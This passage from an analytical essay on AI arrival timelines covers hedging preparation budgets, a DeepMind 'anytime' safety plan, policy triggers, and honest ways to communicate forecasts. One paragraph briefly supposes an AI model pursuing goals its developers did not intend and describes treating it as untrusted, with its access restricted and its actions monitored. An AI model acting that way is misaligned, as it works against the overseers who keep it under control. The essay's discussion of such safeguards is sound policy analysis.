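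The individual estimates varied so much that the first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with the lowest value of every input and 153 with the highest. The inputs have also changed since 2015, when 2035 was the latest date that counted as "soon". Early arrival now looks much more likely, which strengthens the argument, but it also receives far more attention, which weakens it. If the later problem were likely to receive only three times as much work instead of ten, and nothing else had changed, the ratio would fall from 3.3 to about 1.

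A funder can still use the report's method to hedge without changing her forecast. Suppose she believes the probabilities of arrival in 5, 15 and 30 years are 20, 40 and 40 percent, and thinks effort has three times as much leverage in the earliest case. If each doubling of effort on a scenario achieves the same amount, she should divide her budget in proportion to probability times leverage. The weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so she spends 43 percent of her money preparing for arrival in five years, while her forecast for that case stays at 20 percent.

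### A safety plan for short notice

Google DeepMind has built its technical safety plan around the possibility that powerful AI arrives early, without predicting that it will. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the company is highly uncertain about timelines but finds it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. They mean a system that matches the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, made up of safeguards the company could put in place quickly whenever it needed them.

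The plan therefore concentrates on research that fits the way companies already train and run AI models. Other approaches are less rough and might eventually offer strong theoretical guarantees, but they may not be ready in time. To stop people misusing a model, the company tests it for dangerous abilities, limits who can use it and monitors requests. In case the model itself pursues goals its developers didn't intend, the plan treats it as untrusted, restricting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

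To be ready on short notice, Shah and colleagues leave out foundational research that could take many years, although they acknowledge that it might improve safety more. That is reasonable for one company's emergency plan, but if every developer and funder made the same choice and AI took 20 years to arrive, they would have gained little from the extra time. Ord's concern about work whose benefits come late applies here.

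The plan also assumes that developers will keep building AI in broadly the same way as now, using large amounts of computing power and learning from data. If progress with these methods stalled, some of the research would be wasted, but the danger would also shrink. If a different method replaced them, the company would have to fundamentally rethink its approach. Such a change becomes more likely the longer AI takes, so the plan is a better hedge against arrival in 2030 than in 2045.

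### Policies that pay only if AI comes soon

Some preparations are useful whenever AI arrives, so a government can adopt them without settling when that will be. In issue 405 of his newsletter *Import AI* (March 2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the problem that arises when these preparations aren't enough.

Until then, he wrote, he had called only for "no regret" actions, which he thought would be worthwhile whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These included independent testing of AI systems, better monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. But he was increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case he thought these actions would almost certainly fall short.

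The stronger measures he considered would be regrettable if AI took longer to arrive. Extreme security could make a company's staff miserable and slow its research, and the company might later relax it because it found it onerous. Compulsory testing before release would add costs and could provoke a political backlash, as a proposed California law had the year before. Dramatic demonstrations of how criminals could misuse AI might get politicians' attention, but could also give criminals ideas. If the misuse didn't then happen, those who had warned of it would look alarmist, and officials might ignore the next warning.

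A critic on a forum read this as an excuse for an AI company to resist regulation. Other readers replied that Clark was considering the drastic measures more seriously, not rejecting them, and the text supports their reading. Still, his employer would have paid for much of the security and testing, so it matters who judges whether the cost is too high.

His "no regret" list is also open to dispute. Someone who fears a race would regret building more chip factories, particularly if AI came soon. In the ministry's table, every option carries some regret, since even moderate preparation is 20 units worse than the best choice if AI arrives in five years. Few real policies are best for every arrival date, and people who call one "no regret" usually mean that they consider its possible regrets small.

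A government will have less to regret from the drastic measures if it limits how long they last. Suppose compulsory testing costs 10 units a year and would prevent a loss of 300 if AI arrived while the law was in force. A law that expires after three years costs at most 30, so it is worth passing if the chance of arrival within those years exceeds 10 percent. The forecaster whose median is 10 years until arrival puts that chance at 11 percent. That is enough to justify the law without skewing her forecast, and the legislature can ask her for a new one when the law expires.

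The legislature needs her probability of arrival within a particular period, and an early median wouldn't provide it. If she had published a median of five years to create urgency, legislators who inferred the rest of her distribution from it would have overestimated the chance of arrival within three years and might have accepted a much more expensive law.

### Triggers for doing more

A ministry can also start small and commit to doing more when certain signs appear. Suppose it begins with light preparation, but trains extra staff and drafts emergency laws so that it can expand quickly. It estimates its losses at 55 if AI arrives in 5 years, 22 in 15 years and 8 in 30 years. The staged plan's average loss is 23 using the first adviser's probabilities and 11.7 using the second's. Both advisers prefer it to anything in the original table, so they don't have to settle their disagreement before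 the ministry acts.

The staged plan works only if the ministry notices the signs and responds. Otherwise, the ministry will have only light preparation and will suffer the losses that go with it. On the first adviser's probabilities, a failure rate of one in fifteen would make the plan no better than moderate preparation from the start.

Sarma and colleagues suggest watching several indicators at once, including how AI performs on unfamiliar problems, how much AI research it carries out, whether productivity is rising, how much companies spend on training models, and what AI can do in areas such as cyberattacks. They don't want these indicators to trigger automatic responses, so a minister could see them change and still do nothing.

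A trigger must also leave enough time to respond. In Kokotajlo's simple model, AI can replace a company's programmers once it speeds them up by a factor of 20, and the speed-up factor minus 1 doubles every five months. A ministry that needs a year to respond must start 2.4 doublings before that point, so its trigger should be a speed-up factor of about 4.6. If it waits until the factor reaches 10, it will have just over five months.

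Slow monitoring moves the trigger even earlier. If the ministry reviews the evidence once a year, a warning sign that appears the day after a review could go unnoticed for almost twelve months. The ministry would then need two years' notice, so the trigger would be about 1.7. Kokotajlo's median estimate of the actual speed-up was already 2 in August, so on this model the ministry should have started expanding. Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI emerges in the late 2020s.

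AI companies are best placed to measure how much AI speeds up their own research, but each may hesitate to publish figures that could help competitors or attract regulators. Sarma and colleagues propose that companies agree on common measurements, through voluntary commitments or with the government's help. Without such measurements, outsiders would have to infer the speedup from indirect signs, and the ministry's chance of failure could easily exceed the one in fifteen it allows.

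### Honest ways to publish urgency

Forecasters can make the possibility of early arrival hard to ignore without misstating when they expect the milestone. The most complete way is to publish the full probability distribution, define the milestone, and state any conditions, such as nobody deliberately slowing AI down. Many readers can't use a probability curve, so forecasters also have to decide how to describe it in words.

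A forecaster advising officials might divide her forecast by terms of office. Ord does this with Kokotajlo's distribution from before his November revision. It gave a 28 percent chance that AI would match top human experts during the current US presidential term, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for later. A president's staff can see that AI has a serious possibility of reaching this level during the current term, although the next is more likely.

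Uncertain forecasts are harder to communicate in ordinary conversation. A reader of Ord's essay complained that friends found "between 2030 and 2040" uselessly vague. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think AI will probably arrive before 2040. This conveys both urgency and uncertainty, but given his own beliefs, Ord could replace "can't rule out" with something more definite, such as "about a one-in-five chance within five years, and better than even by 2040".

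Another reader recommended giving three dates, the ones by which the forecaster thinks the chance of arrival is 25, 50 and 75 percent. American colleges report their students' test scores in a similar way. For the forecaster with a median wait of 10 years, the dates would be about 5, 10 and 20 years away. The first reader doubted that most friends would understand even that, and nobody in the discussion had tested it. A forecaster can easily check this by asking a few people what they think her statement means before publishing it.

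If she wants to recommend a deadline, she can use the quantile rule to derive it from a stated cost ratio. She might say, "My median is 10 years. If being a year late is four times as bad for you as being a year early, I recommend being ready in 4.3 years." A regulator gets an early deadline and the reason for it, and the electricity company can see that the deadline isn't meant for it.

A deadline for preparing also helps with audiences that want only one date. The ministry that prepares only for events within its five-year budget might ignore a median of 2035, but "be ready by 2030" falls within that period. The statement is honest as long as the forecaster presents 2030 as a deadline for preparing and still says 2035 when asked when she expects AI. Some listeners will confuse the two anyway, so she should give both dates together whenever she can.

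These methods should work at least as well as a skewed date for anyone willing to consider two numbers. No experiment has compared them directly for AI, but the road-salting and token-game experiments support giving people the odds along with any recommendation. A skewed date could work better only for people who would ignore a labelled deadline but act on a false forecast. A defender of the fourth premise has to show that such people exist, that they matter, and that the forecaster can reach them without misleading everyone else.

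Scenarios also need a label giving the probability that AI will arrive at least as early as in the story. The chance that every event in a detailed story will happen is close to zero, and is a poor guide to whether AI will come early. If a story contains five independent events that each have a 50 percent probability, all five will happen only about 3 percent of the time. One *AI 2027* author, discussing the scenario's date in a comment on Ord's essay, thought it fine to choose a year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of one's forecast, provided the forecaster is open about it.

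That range is generous, since a forecaster who sets a scenario at her 15th percentile is 85 percent confident that AI will arrive later. She could publish a late scenario beside it, with its own probability, so that readers don't take the early one for her prediction. She could also put the probability in the title, where journalists are less likely to leave it out. "A one-in-four chance of AI by 2028" would probably attract fewer readers than "AI 2027", but if 2028 ended without AI, those readers would know that she had thought that outcome more likely.
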